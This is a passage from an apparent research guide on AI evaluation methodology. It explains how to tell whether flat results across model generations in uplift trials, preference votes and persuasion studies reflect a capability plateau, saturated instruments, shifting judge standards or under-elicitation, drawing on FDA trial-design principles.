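A trial can also understate a model's ability because participants draw out only part of it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), using eight sets of computer-based biology problems. The study, by the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and others, had 57 participants, who spent up to 13 hours on a problem. Ten had no science background and alternated between using several leading models and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific training and programming experience, and most did one coding task each.

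The researchers report that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the control group (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% in the control group and just over 17% with AI, or roughly 3.4 times as high. Perfect accuracy with AI would have made it 20 times as high, so the measure had plenty of room for a larger effect.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On one set of molecular biology questions, models alone scored 0.492 and assisted novices scored 0.253. On another benchmark, LAB-Bench, models alone scored 0.605 and assisted novices scored 0.422.

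A simple model shows what this does to a curve. Suppose a person who would score h alone adopts the AI's answer on a fraction r of questions, and the AI's accuracy is m. The assisted score is then

r × m + (1 − r) × h

On the molecular biology questions, r can't have been above 0.51, the value it would have if the novices would have scored zero alone. On LAB-Bench, it can't have been above 0.70. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, where people also did far worse than the models they used, the same reasoning puts r below 0.37. These limits are rough because people may reject wrong answers more often than right ones, and in the biology study they may not have picked the best available model.

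If r stays the same, a 20-point improvement in the model raises the assisted score by 20r points, so an r of 0.5 would halve the slope of the curve but not flatten it. User behaviour would produce a true plateau only if people adopted less of the AI's advice as it improved, or if the task depended on something that advice can't supply.

Zhang and colleagues found signs that the participants trusted the models too little. About 83% tried to check the models' answers, about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers, and people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. The last finding is a correlation, so it doesn't show that telling people to defer would raise their scores.

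The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where assisted novices scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions. But the researchers stopped collecting data on the exam early because a few participants had found some of its questions online. The novices may therefore have added less than the difference in scores.

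The materials given to the control group can also eliminate the AI's measured effect. On one long task, everyone received the research paper that described the key method, and the groups scored about the same (0.534 with AI and 0.582 without). The researchers think the paper reduced the task from finding the method to interpreting it. If a later round of a trial gave the control group better materials, the AI's measured effect would shrink for a reason unrelated to the AI.

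### Human-side limit or under-elicitation

When users keep a model from performing as well as it could, the cause is under-elicitation if better training, prompts or software would close the gap, and a human-side limit if not. On written tasks, the evidence mostly favours under-elicitation. Where a model alone scores higher than people using it on the same questions, it already has the ability, and a person who copied out its answers would get the higher score.

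Anthropic tested this in the Mythos Preview round by also running the model five times without a person. Those runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, close to the 4.3 for people using the model. This suggests that the users, who were PhD biologists, were getting most of what the model could do on its own, though the result may not apply to novices. Better training in how to use the model would probably not have helped the biologists much, and the remaining failures were mainly the model's.

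Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 gave more help to people with more scientific expertise. But in one exercise, two of the three teams with a general biologist outperformed all three teams with a relevant expert. Every team also had a specialist in using language models, so the exercise can't show how much the specialists contributed.

The evidence on hands-on work is harder to judge. Several observations in the Active Site trial are consistent with under-elicitation. Participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models. But people who used the models more didn't do significantly better on the one task where the researchers tested this. The estimated odds ratio was 1.39 (interval 0.71 to 2.73), which is consistent with either a substantial benefit or none.

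Other observations suggest that written advice has limits. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because watching someone do a task teaches things that text can't. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI users became less convinced that the models were helping. Part of the problem was that the models often gave wrong answers on one of the core tasks, a limit of mid-2025 models that newer ones may already have overcome.

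No group in the trial had an experienced scientist as a coach, so the trial can't show how many novices would finish in eight weeks with the best help available. If a coached group also finished only about 6% of the time, the limit would be the novices or the schedule, and a better model couldn't be expected to raise the completion rate. If the coached group did much better, there would be room for a model to improve on these results.

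## Apply the checks to ratings and preference votes

In an assistance trial, someone can check whether a participant finished the task. When people rate a chatbot's answers or vote for the better of two, their opinion is the only record of quality. Scores can therefore level off because the judges can't see further improvement as easily as because the models have stopped improving.

### Scores and side-by-side votes

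In an absolute rating, a judge scores a single answer, for example from 1 to 5, so the judge has to keep a steady idea of what a 4 means. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians rated four chatbots' answers to 222 questions. Claude averaged 4.02, Gemini 3.81, GPT-4o 3.75 and Llama 3.38, and the statistical tests separated only Llama from the others.

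In a side-by-side vote, a person picks the better of two answers. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with checklist scoring. The researchers prompted one model to write legal documents at three intended levels of quality, from "intermediate" to "excellent". Then 51 lawyers scored some of the documents against an expert-written checklist and chose between pairs of others. The average rank correlation with the intended order, calculated for each task, was 0.908 for the choices and 0.150 for the scores. A choice took 1.9 minutes, compared with 4.7 for a score. The scores were spread across the whole range, so a ceiling does not explain their low correlation.

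Individual choices were still noisy. The lawyers picked the better document only 66.9% of the time, and the near-perfect ranking came from pooling many choices. Length also seems to have influenced their choices. The better documents were usually longer, and when the researchers reversed this, they estimated about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference beyond chance was associated with length. This isn't necessarily a bias, since a thorough legal document often has to be long.

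### Ratings with no top

The Bradley–Terry model turns votes into ratings. It gives the probability that model A beats model B as

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) ÷ 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. The 400 comes from the Elo system for rating chess players. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 means odds of ten to one. The software looks for the ratings that make all the recorded votes most likely, so it can compare two models that never met through the opponents they share.

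These ratings have no maximum, so answers can't pile up at the top. They also have no fixed zero, so adding 100 points to every model's rating changes none of the predictions. A rating therefore describes only how a model does against the others in the pool, as Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* explains.

A rating can still stop rising if judges no longer see the difference between answers. Suppose each new generation of a model writes the better answer to 90% of prompts. If judges always saw the difference, each generation would be rated 382 points above the last. If they can tell the answers apart on only a share d of prompts and guess on the rest, the newer model wins 0.9d + 0.5(1 − d) of the votes.

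| Generations compared | Prompts where judges can tell | Votes for the newer model | Rating gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 60% | 74% | 182 |
| Second and third | 30% | 62% | 85 |
| Third and fourth | 10% | 54% | 28 |

The gains shrink even though each generation improves by the same amount. Even if the fourth generation were better on every prompt, it could win only 55% of the votes, a lead of 35 rating points. This is instrument saturation, even though the rating scale has no maximum, because the judges are part of the instrument.

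Judges can still separate the leading models on some tasks. In *DSArena* (2026), people cast 2,038 votes on data-science reports, and Claude Opus 5 finished 133 points ahead of the runner-up (95% interval 72.5 to 195.6).

### Voters who became harder to please

Chatbot Arena voters make both kinds of judgement on one screen, since they can choose a winner, which is a relative judgement, or vote "both are bad", which is an absolute one. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million Arena votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024. They looked only at models that could not have changed, such as dated versions that companies promise to leave alone and models anyone can download. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, which is large next to the average share of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs received many votes in both years, and the share rose in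 every one, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The rankings stayed stable. Among voters who picked a winner in 2024, the share choosing the stronger model had no trend (0.00 points a month). Over those seven and a half months, the data rule out a change of more than about 2 points either way, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. In 2023, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, but only 8% of the votes come from that year.

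Arena kept replacing its models with better ones. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical model from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. But the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Anyone tracking only that share would have seen no sign of progress in those 15 months.

The unchanged models give a rough idea of how much progress the share concealed. In August 2024, voters rejected the same pair 17.8 percentage points more often than in May 2023. Subtracting that from 20.6% leaves about 3%, roughly what the voters of May 2023 might have rejected. Subtracting points is crude so close to zero, and the 17.8 has a standard error of 2.7, but most of the rejections in 2024 seem to come from voters' higher standards.

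### Prompts, servers and page design

Something other than the voters, such as harder questions, could have caused the rise. Chen and colleagues adjusted for the prompt's language, whether it involved code or mathematics, and seven labels for difficulty, and the rise was still 1.63 points a month. It was 1.30 points on easy English prompts with a single question and answer. The public data contain no prompt text, so the researchers could not compare verdicts on identical prompts.

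A company might also run an unchanged model with new settings, such as a lower limit on answer length. The rise was 1.16 points a month among models whose answers stayed the same length, and 2.12 among models that anyone can download.

Arena's programmers changed the voting page 56 times during the period. If a new layout had encouraged people to reject answers, the share should have jumped at those dates. At the 11 largest changes, the share moved by an average of 1.6 points, up or down, the same as at 36 comparison dates. Between changes, it still rose by 1.03 points a month.

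Individual voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month, and newcomers' first votes were harsher by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. Voters are identified by network address, so some "voters" may be several people. Seeing a strong model in the previous round did not make the next verdict harsher, which suggests that voters' standards shift slowly. We can't tell from the votes whether people wanted better answers or had learned to spot more flaws in the same ones.

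To remove the drift, the researchers used the unchanged models as references for one another. For each of 18 models with plenty of votes, they estimated how much harsher voters had become each month, using only pairs that did not include that model. They then subtracted this estimate from the model's own results. For example, if voters rejected the other pairs 5 points more often in June than in January, and the model's own pairs 6 points more often, 1 point would remain. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting significantly worse, by 1.40 points a month on average. Afterwards the average was 0.19, and three models still had a significant rise in rejections.

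### How many votes it takes

A flat rating may also mean that there are too few votes. If judges who pick a winner truly prefer the newer model with probability 0.5 + δ, the number of such votes needed to detect this at the usual 5% level is

(1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 4δ²

where 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detection. On Arena's unchanged pairs, about 36% of votes named no winner, so the total has to be larger.

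| True preference | Rating gap | Votes that name a winner | All votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 35 | 780 | 1,200 |
| 52 to 48 | 14 | 4,900 | 7,700 |
| 51 to 49 | 7 | 19,600 | 30,700 |

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, applied the same formula, with a 90% chance of detection, to 34 pairs of Arena models that had at least 200 such votes each. Half the pairs had a preference of at least 82 to 18, which 26 votes are enough to detect. But in six pairs the preference was 60 to 40 or closer, and a typical pair in this group would need about 500 votes. That estimate rests on only six pairs, and the sample probably underrepresents close pairs, since Lee finds that comparisons with a clear winner tend to get more votes. Lee concludes that inconclusive results often come from too few votes rather than from equally good models.

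Optimizing how votes are distributed across prompts seldom helps. Lee proves that if the newer model's advantage is spread thinly over all kinds of prompts, no method does substantially better than sampling prompts in their natural proportions. If the advantage is concentrated in a few kinds, a small first round of votes can identify them. But when Lee tested this approach by replaying the human votes from MT-Bench, a fixed set of prompts chosen by researchers, the average chance of detecting a difference rose only from 6.7% to 8.1%.

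Choosing better prompts may help more. For the same pairs of models, results varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Arena as on MT-Bench. Part of that gap could be an artefact, because nearly every Arena prompt had a single vote, so one judge's arbitrary choice counts as a difference between prompts. Arena's operator, LMArena, has also launched a ranking based only on the hardest prompts from expert users. Its *Studying the Frontier*, which uses data from December 2025, recommends this ranking for telling the leading models apart. A lead on such prompts may be larger than the difference most users would notice in their own questions.

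### What a tie means

Rating systems usually treat a tie as evidence that two models are equal. Lee's data partly support this, since 21.1% of votes were ties in the typical close pair, compared with 11.4% in the typical pair. But *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that, in 106,000 Arena votes, ties were about as common between models with similar ratings as between models further apart. The prompt mattered more, with ties 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones, where both models can give the same correct answer. Leaving ties out of the ratings made them slightly better at predicting later votes. The two studies may disagree because Lee's result depends on only 34 heavily judged pairs.

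When a rating is flat, researchers can therefore sort the ties by prompt difficulty. If the ties are concentrated on easy prompts while raters still pick winners on hard ones, the easy prompts have saturated.

Counting ties or "both are bad" votes as half a win for each side can also flatten a curve. Suppose the stronger model wins two-thirds of the votes that name a winner. If 64% of all votes name a winner, its lead is 75 points. If voters adopt a higher standard and that share drops to 50%, the lead falls to 58, although nobody has changed their mind about which model is better. Leaving out the votes without a winner gives a lead of about 120 points in both cases. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) reports that Bradley–Terry rankings did poorly when a large share of comparisons were draws.

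The share of ties also depends on the question. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a framework in which 23,404 people in the US and UK each talked to two anonymous models at once about a topic of their choice. After at least three exchanges, they compared the models on five questions. Ties made up 10% of the answers about the overall winner and 65% of those about trust, ethics and safety.

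Petrova and colleagues give two possible explanations for the 65%. The models may have become equally safe, or safety may be hard to judge in a conversation like this. They lean towards the second explanation, because ordinary conversations seldom give a model the chance to behave badly. About 72% of the conversations were requests for information.

Their statistical model can't show whether the AI models never differ on safety or the judges never get to see them differ. It gives each question its own tendency to produce ties, ν, separate from the AI models' skill. If the AI models are equally good, the probability of a tie is ν ÷ (2 + ν), so a 65% tie rate implies a ν of about 3.7 and a 10% rate implies about 0.2. A large ν fits the data under either explanation. Researchers could stage conversations that test safety directly, such as a request for risky medical advice, and see whether the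 ties persist.

### Equal models or judges who can't tell

When two models split the votes evenly, the easiest check is to show the same judges some of the pairs again, with left and right swapped. If they pick the same answer 95% of the time, they see a difference but disagree with each other about which answer is better. If they pick the same answer about half the time, they are guessing, either because the answers are equally good or because the judges can't tell which is better.

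Planted errors can separate those two cases. Researchers insert a mistake of the kind the newer model is supposed to avoid, such as a wrong dose, into sound answers and ask judges to choose between the two versions. If judges pick the sound version 95% of the time, they would probably have noticed if one model made fewer such mistakes, so an even vote is good evidence that the models make them equally often. If they pick it 55% of the time, they notice the mistake in about 10% of cases and guess in the rest, so a model that never made the mistake would win only 55% of the votes against one that always did.

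The planted error must be about as hard to spot as the real ones, or the test will make the judges look better than they are. Yang and colleagues took this precaution when they created three levels of legal writing. They deliberately chose a method that produced differences an AI judge could identify less than 70% of the time, compared with up to 90% for other methods.

The evidence that expert judges solve this problem is mixed. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 votes from 357 clinicians, who asked their own medical questions and compared two models' answers. GPT-4o ranked above o1, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. Clinicians gave reasons for 153 votes, citing depth and detail in about a third of them and accuracy in only about a fifth. They may have been right to prefer GPT-4o for their purposes, and the reasons cover only about a tenth of the votes, but the result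 shows that we can't assume expert votes measure correctness.

Experts seem to notice things that the public misses. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts and a group of online workers rate 200 conversations in which one person supported another through a personal problem. The experts agreed with one another fairly well on most criteria, but how much they agreed on a criterion was only weakly related to how closely the online workers matched them on it (a correlation of 0.17). The supportive replies came from people, so this is indirect evidence about judging AI. The most direct test would give experts and the public the same pairs of answers from leading models, and none of these studies did that.

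An AI judge that replaces public voters can be consistent and still disagree with people. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with stories by the related model DeepSeek-V3. An AI judge almost always preferred R1's stories, while the seven human judges chose them an estimated 42.9% of the time.

Judges may also need more time or better tools. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that choosing between two long factual, coding or mathematical answers takes a good knowledge of the subject and careful thought. Tools don't guarantee a clear winner, though. On BigCodeArena, where voters can run the code that the models write, Lee found that 41% of model pairs had a preference of 60 to 40 or closer. That figure includes pairs with as few as ten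 votes, so it is only a rough guide.

Researchers could give a random half of the judges a calculator, a search engine and twice the time, and give the other half only the usual rating page. If the newer model wins 62% of the votes with tools and 51% without, the usual setup was missing an improvement. If it wins 51% in both groups, and the judges with tools catch most of the errors that the researchers planted, the models are probably about equal on those kinds of errors.

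## Run the experiment that separates the explanations, and decide

Planted errors show whether judges would have noticed an improvement. Persuasion experiments and assistance trials need the same kind of check, which reanalysing old answers can't provide. Researchers have to give participants a treatment that should work better and see whether scores rise.

### A control that should work better

Drug researchers face this problem when a new drug does no better than a placebo. Either the drug doesn't work, or the trial would have missed the benefit of even an effective drug. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the US edition of an international guideline, uses the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from a less effective one. A trial demonstrates its assay sensitivity when it finds a difference, but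 not when it finds none.

Researchers can get the missing evidence by adding a positive control, a treatment known to be stronger. In the three-arm trial the FDA recommends, one group takes the new drug, one a placebo and one an established drug. If only the established drug beats the placebo, the new drug is probably ineffective. If neither does, we learn little about the new drug.

*Effect of Hypericum perforatum (St John's wort) in major depressive disorder* (2002) compared the herb with a placebo and the antidepressant sertraline in 340 people with depression over eight weeks. Scores on a standard depression scale fell by 8.7 points with the herb, 9.2 with the placebo and 10.5 with sertraline. Sertraline did not significantly beat the placebo on either main outcome, although it did on a secondary one. Without the sertraline group, the trial would have looked like strong evidence against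 the herb. The researchers acknowledged that low assay sensitivity, meaning a limited ability to detect a real effect, might explain the result, but noted that nothing in the data favoured the herb.

The size of the control's effect matters too. The FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026) covers drugs that may cause dangerous heart rhythms by lengthening the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat. Regulators worry about a lengthening of around 5 milliseconds. A study that detects a much larger effect from the control drug may still be unable to detect 5 milliseconds. The FDA therefore suggests checking the control at times when its effect is weaker, or choosing a control that usually has an effect close to 5 milliseconds.

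A study of AI persuasion likewise needs a strong control and a weak one. If an expert moves people by 17 points, then people can move further than the 10.8 points the newest model achieved, but the study may still be unable to detect another gain of 1.5 points, like the one between the second and third generations. If, as before, the standard deviation is 27 points and an earlier answer explains 64% of the variance, detecting a 1.5-point gain takes about 1,800 people per arm.

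Weakening a copy of the newest model is an easy way to make a control whose effect is moderately smaller. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human speed and message length in 2026, its effect fell by 4.2 points. A milder limit should produce a smaller gap, but researchers would have to measure it in a pilot first.

Strong controls are harder to find. Hackenburg and colleagues paid 56 elite debaters £30 an hour for about eight hours of preparation each. With bonuses and prizes, that came to about £25,000, before any pay for the conversations. Yet the highest of 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. A text chat with an expert is therefore no longer a stronger treatment than a leading model, so it can't show that people could move further than the model moves them. A long face-to-face conversation might still be stronger, but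 that would need testing.

Researchers should also decide in advance what they will do if the control fails. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) tested ways of steering language models towards more empathetic replies. Its six volunteer raters first had to put pairs of calibration examples in the right order. They couldn't do so reliably, so the paper reported the effect on human judgements as unmeasurable with that panel rather than as zero.

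### Participants with more room to move

If the scale caused scores to level off, the newest model should still beat its predecessor among people who start far from the top. To test this, researchers can recruit opponents of the policy, pick a less popular policy or, in an assistance trial, set harder tasks. The main drawback is that they may have to screen out many people to find enough who start low.

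The result can mislead if the people with more headroom also differ in other ways. Opponents of a policy may have firmer views than its supporters, so a better model could fail to move them even though the scale has room. One solution is to randomize which side the AI argues. Someone who starts at 85 on a 0–100 scale has 15 points of headroom if the AI argues for the policy and 85 if it argues against. The groups with more and less headroom then contain the same kinds of people, although a model may be better at attacking a policy than at defending it.

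Researchers should not rely on comparing the gains of people with high and low starting scores. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* estimates that testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many people as testing the effect itself. If detecting a 1.5-point gain takes 1,800 people per arm, showing that two groups' gains differ by that much would take about 7,200 per arm. Recruiting only people with plenty of headroom and comparing the two newest models among them is usually cheaper.

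### An old model in every round

When researchers repeat an unchanged model as an anchor, they should use the strongest old one available. If people now move a quarter less than they used to, the third generation's effect drops from 10.5 points to 7.9, while the first generation's drops from 6 to 4.5. Detecting the larger drop takes about 1,200 people per group in each round, and detecting the smaller one takes about 3,700.

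At the £12 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants, a 20-minute session costs £4, so an extra arm of 2,000 people costs £8,000. Comparing the new model with last year's published figure instead saves that money, but it makes the old study a historical control. The FDA warns that such comparisons are prone to bias because the groups may differ in ways that nobody measured, and it expects them to show a much larger difference than a randomized trial would need to show.

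The control group needs to be rerun too, particularly in assistance trials. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological capabilities, notes that search engines increasingly include AI and that participants may use chatbots after hours. Suppose people score 60 with the AI and 25 without it. If a fifth of the control group secretly uses an equally good AI, the control average rises to 32 and the measured effect drops from 35 points to 28. A better model could then produce the same measured effect as its predecessor did a year earlier. Retesting the old model unchanged can reveal the problem, because its measured effect will shrink too.

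### Other outcomes and longer conversations

When the main question may be too easy to agree with, researchers can add an outcome with a higher limit or no limit, such as how much participants donate, how many tasks they finish in an hour, or which of two answers they choose. These outcomes often have limits too. In the 2026 donation experiment, participants could give no more than the £1 bonus.

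Adding a second outcome is easy because the same participants can provide both, but the second may measure something different. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. Prompts that told the model to provide information had relatively large effects on attitudes but not on actions such as signing a petition. If a new model raises donations while stated support stays flat, the support question may have saturated, or the model may have become better at getting people to act. A gain on a harder question about the same attitude is stronger evidence of saturation than a gain in a different behaviour.

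*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends that assistance trials measure success at several key points in the task, which means paying someone to observe or grade each step.

A longer or more interactive format tests whether the study gave the models enough opportunity to show a difference in capability. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated that interactive conversations persuade more than single messages, other things being equal, but the estimate came from few studies and might reflect overfitting. The experiment has to test both the old and the new model in the longer format. If an hour of conversation adds 4 points to each model's effect, the plateau is higher, but the new model still does no better than the old one.

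Participants also drop out of long sessions. In the 2026 experiments, 3.5% to 5% of participants who had started a conversation left before giving a final answer, and in two of the four experiments the rate differed between conditions. The rate will probably be higher in an hour-long session. If the people who stay are the ones who enjoy arguing with an AI, the format will look more persuasive than it is.

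### Equal effort on both models

*Frontier Lag* cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that differences due to elicitation on some tasks were much larger than differences between model versions. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) describes the problem this creates for comparing models. If one team tests model A with its best scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and manages its work) and another tests model B with its own, the scores reflect the scaffolds as well as the models.

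The FDA gives a similar warning about drug trials, where an old drug may look worse only because patients took too low a dose. So when researchers develop a better prompt for the newest model, they should put the same effort into prompting its predecessor. Otherwise, they may mistake the effect of the better prompt for progress between model generations.

When researchers try many prompts, the best result is also partly luck. Suppose they test eight equally good prompts on 100 people each. By chance alone, the best one will look about 2.3 points better than the average. They should use one group of participants to choose the prompt and another to measure its effect. Small pilots exaggerate effects in the same way. In *Detection != Reliable Control*, one effect fell from 1.38 to 0.62 points when the researchers increased the sample from 8 to 50.

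Researchers need a stopping rule because there is always another prompt to try. They could give each model eight prompts, one round of further training and a fixed number of staff hours, and publish these limits in advance. The result then supports a claim about what researchers can get from the model with that much effort. This is weaker than a claim about the model's full ability, but others can check it.

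### What each explanation predicts

The table lists the results to expect from these tests under each explanation. "The gap" is the difference between the newest model's effect and its predecessor's.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it | Minimum evidence for asserting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability plateau | The gap stays close to zero with more headroom, harder outcomes, longer formats and better prompts | A gap opens in any of these conditions | The models are equivalent within a margin set in advance, a control of about that size was detectable, and both models received the same serious elicitation effort |
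| Instrument saturation | The gap opens with more headroom or a harder question | The levelling is the same among people with plenty of headroom, and a stronger treatment scores well above the models | The gap reappears on a harder instrument with the same models, prompts and kind of participants |
| Human-side limit | Different strong treatments all stop at about the same level, away from the end of the scale | Any treatment moves the same kind of people clearly further | At least two different treatments stop at that level, including one that moves people further on other topics |
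| Shifting standard | An unchanged old model has a smaller effect than before | The old model scores as before | The old model's effect falls by more than chance would explain, with the same protocol and similar participants |
| Under-elicitation | The newest model gains more than its predecessor from better prompts, fewer refusals or a longer format | Equal, serious effort on both models leaves the gap unchanged | The newest model pulls ahead under better conditions, and the result holds with new participants |

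A human-side limit is the hardest explanation to establish, because the only evidence for it is treatments that failed to do better. Someone could always find a stronger treatment.

### Solving the constructed case

In the hypothetical study, four generations of a model shifted opinion by 6, 9, 10.5 and 10.8 points. The researchers now run another round, with 2,000 people in each main arm, and reanalyse the answers they already have.

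About 5% of the people who talked to the fourth model answered 100, so the ceiling hid only about 5% of any small gain. For the ceiling to shrink a 1.5-point gain to 0.3, about 80% of answers would have had to be at 100. Among people who started below 40, who had plenty of room to move up the scale, the four effects were 8, 12, 14 and 14.4 points, which level off in the same way. Instrument saturation is therefore very unlikely.

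When the researchers run the third model again with new participants, it scores 10.4 points instead of 10.5. If participants had become a quarter harder to persuade, it would have scored about 7.9, so the researchers can rule out a shift of that size.

The researchers also pay experts to spend an hour face to face with each of 110 participants, who move by 17 points on average (95% interval about 14 to 20). So the scale can register effects well above 10.8 points, and these people can move further. This rules out a human-side limit at 10.8 points and leaves a capability plateau or under-elicitation. Part of the difference between the models and the experts may be due to the format, since the models had only a few minutes of text to work with.

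To separate those two explanations, the researchers develop prompts for the third and fourth models with the same budget, choose the best prompt for each, and test both on new participants.

| | Original prompt | Best prompt found |
|---|---|---|
| Third generation | 10.5 | 11.6 |
| Fourth generation | 10.8 | 14.0 |

The fourth model reaches 14 points, and its lead over the third grows from 0.3 to 2.4 points (95% interval 1.4 to 3.4). The flat step was due to under-elicitation. The original prompt worked almost as well as any other prompt for the third model but did not bring out the fourth model's full capability.

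The verdict applies only to the last step of the curve. The first two generations might also improve with better prompts, so nobody yet knows whether the gains between generations are shrinking. To find out, the researchers would have to give all four models the same treatment.

The round costs about £63,000 in pay at the rates above, with experts paid the £140 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid professional canvassers. That includes £40,000 for five arms of 2,000 people, £17,000 for the experts and their participants, and £6,000 for a prompt search with 1,600 people.

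### If one result had been different

Each row of the table below changes one result and keeps the rest of the round as described until that result settles the question.

| Changed result | New verdict |
|---|---|
| The third model also reaches 14 points with its best prompt | Under-elicitation and a capability plateau: both models could do better, but the fourth is no better than the third |
| Neither model improves with any prompt or with an hour to talk | Capability plateau, for this policy and this amount of elicitation effort |
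| The third model scores 7.9 when run again, while the fourth scores 10.8 | Shifting standard: the fourth is 2.9 points better with today's participants |
| A harder question, such as whether people would campaign for the policy, rises by 4 points with each generation | Probably instrument saturation: the original question was too easy, even though few people answered 100 |

A weak expert would have been the most misleading change. If the face-to-face conversation had moved people by only 11 points, humans and machines would have seemed to reach the same limit. The researchers might then have stopped before the 14-point run, which would have disproved that limit. So a claim that the limit lies in the participants needs a control that has already moved people further on another topic.

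### Two explanations at once

If each repair recovers only part of the missing gain, more than one explanation may hold. In the earlier example, refusals and the top of the scale together hid 2.2 of the fourth model's 13 points.

Researchers can test both repairs with a factorial design, which randomly assigns participants across every combination of the two. The FDA cites a factorial trial showing that aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase each independently reduced deaths after a heart attack. In the AI example, the results would be as follows if the longer scale keeps the same spacing as the old one.

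| | Original scale | Longer scale |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals left in | 10.8 | 11.7 |
| Refusals fixed | 12.0 | 13.0 |

Each repair raises the effect, whichever is done first, so both explanations are correct. Every participant contributes to both comparisons, so this design needs fewer participants than two separate experiments. The researchers should run the same design with the third model to see how much of the recovered effect reflects progress between generations.

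### What to report when the tests cannot decide

Many teams won't have the money for every test, and some tests will give unclear results. A report should then include three things.

The report should give the range within which the curve is flat. With 2,000 people per arm, the 0.3-point gain from the third to the fourth generation has a 90% interval from about −0.5 to 1.1 points, so the researchers can rule out a gain larger than 1.1 points under the tested conditions.

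It should also give the smallest gain the study could reliably detect, about 1.4 points, and the largest effect the study registered, the experts' 17 points. If the study had no positive control, readers need to know that nobody has shown it could register anything above the plateau.

Finally, the report should name the explanations that remain and the tests that nobody ran. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) does this for HealthBench, a medical benchmark on which extra computing power brought little improvement. It lists three possible causes, which may be acting in combination: a real limit on the models' knowledge, saturation of the judge that scores the answers, and a scaffold that didn't suit the task.

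If the researchers in the constructed case had stopped before the prompt tests, they could have written: "Among UK adults discussing this policy by text, with one prompt, the fourth model was at most 1.1 points more persuasive than the third. The scale, a change in participants and a human-side limit do not explain this. We did not test other prompts or longer conversations, so the result may reflect a plateau in ability or under-elicitation."

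### When a safety decision depends on the answer

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards if a model can shift opinion by 13 points. With the original prompt, the fourth model's effect is 10.8 points (90% interval about 10.0 to 11.6). The whole interval is below the threshold, but the same model reaches 14 points with a better prompt. The interval accounts for chance in who took part but not for untried prompts, so a safety decision should use the best effect that serious elicitation can produce.

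The two errors are rarely equally harmful. Wrongly reporting a plateau can leave a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, while wrongly assuming hidden progress leads to unnecessary safeguards, which may stop charities from using the model in their campaigns. If the first error is 20 times as harmful as the second, the developer should add safeguards whenever the chance that the model is over the threshold exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%.

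A flat result lowers that chance more when the study is more sensitive. Suppose the developer initially estimates a 30% chance that the model is over the threshold, and the study has a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Chance that the study would detect a model over the threshold | Chance that the model is over it after a flat result |
|---|---|
| 20% | 27% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 95% | 2% |

A flat result from an insensitive study is weak evidence. Even the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect isn't enough when missing a dangerous model is this much worse than a false alarm, so the developer should either add safeguards or run a more sensitive study. If missing a dangerous model were only five times as bad as a false alarm, safeguards would be warranted only when the probability of danger exceeded about 17%, and a flat result from the 80% study would be enough to go without them.

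Drug regulators also require more than a non-significant result. To avoid extra heart monitoring in later trials, a drugmaker generally has to show that the upper end of the 90% interval for QT lengthening is below 10 milliseconds. Without a positive control or reassuring laboratory evidence, the FDA is reluctant to conclude that a drug has no effect on the QT interval.

A developer that wants to avoid crossing a safety threshold also has less incentive to be careful when it tests whether a new model is more dangerous than the last. The FDA's 2001 guideline points out that researchers have less reason to run a careful trial when they hope to show similarity rather than a difference, because many of the mistakes that hide differences help them. The developer can make a flat result more credible by publishing the margin, the elicitation budget and the required result for the positive control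 before the study begins, and by letting an outside group run the control.

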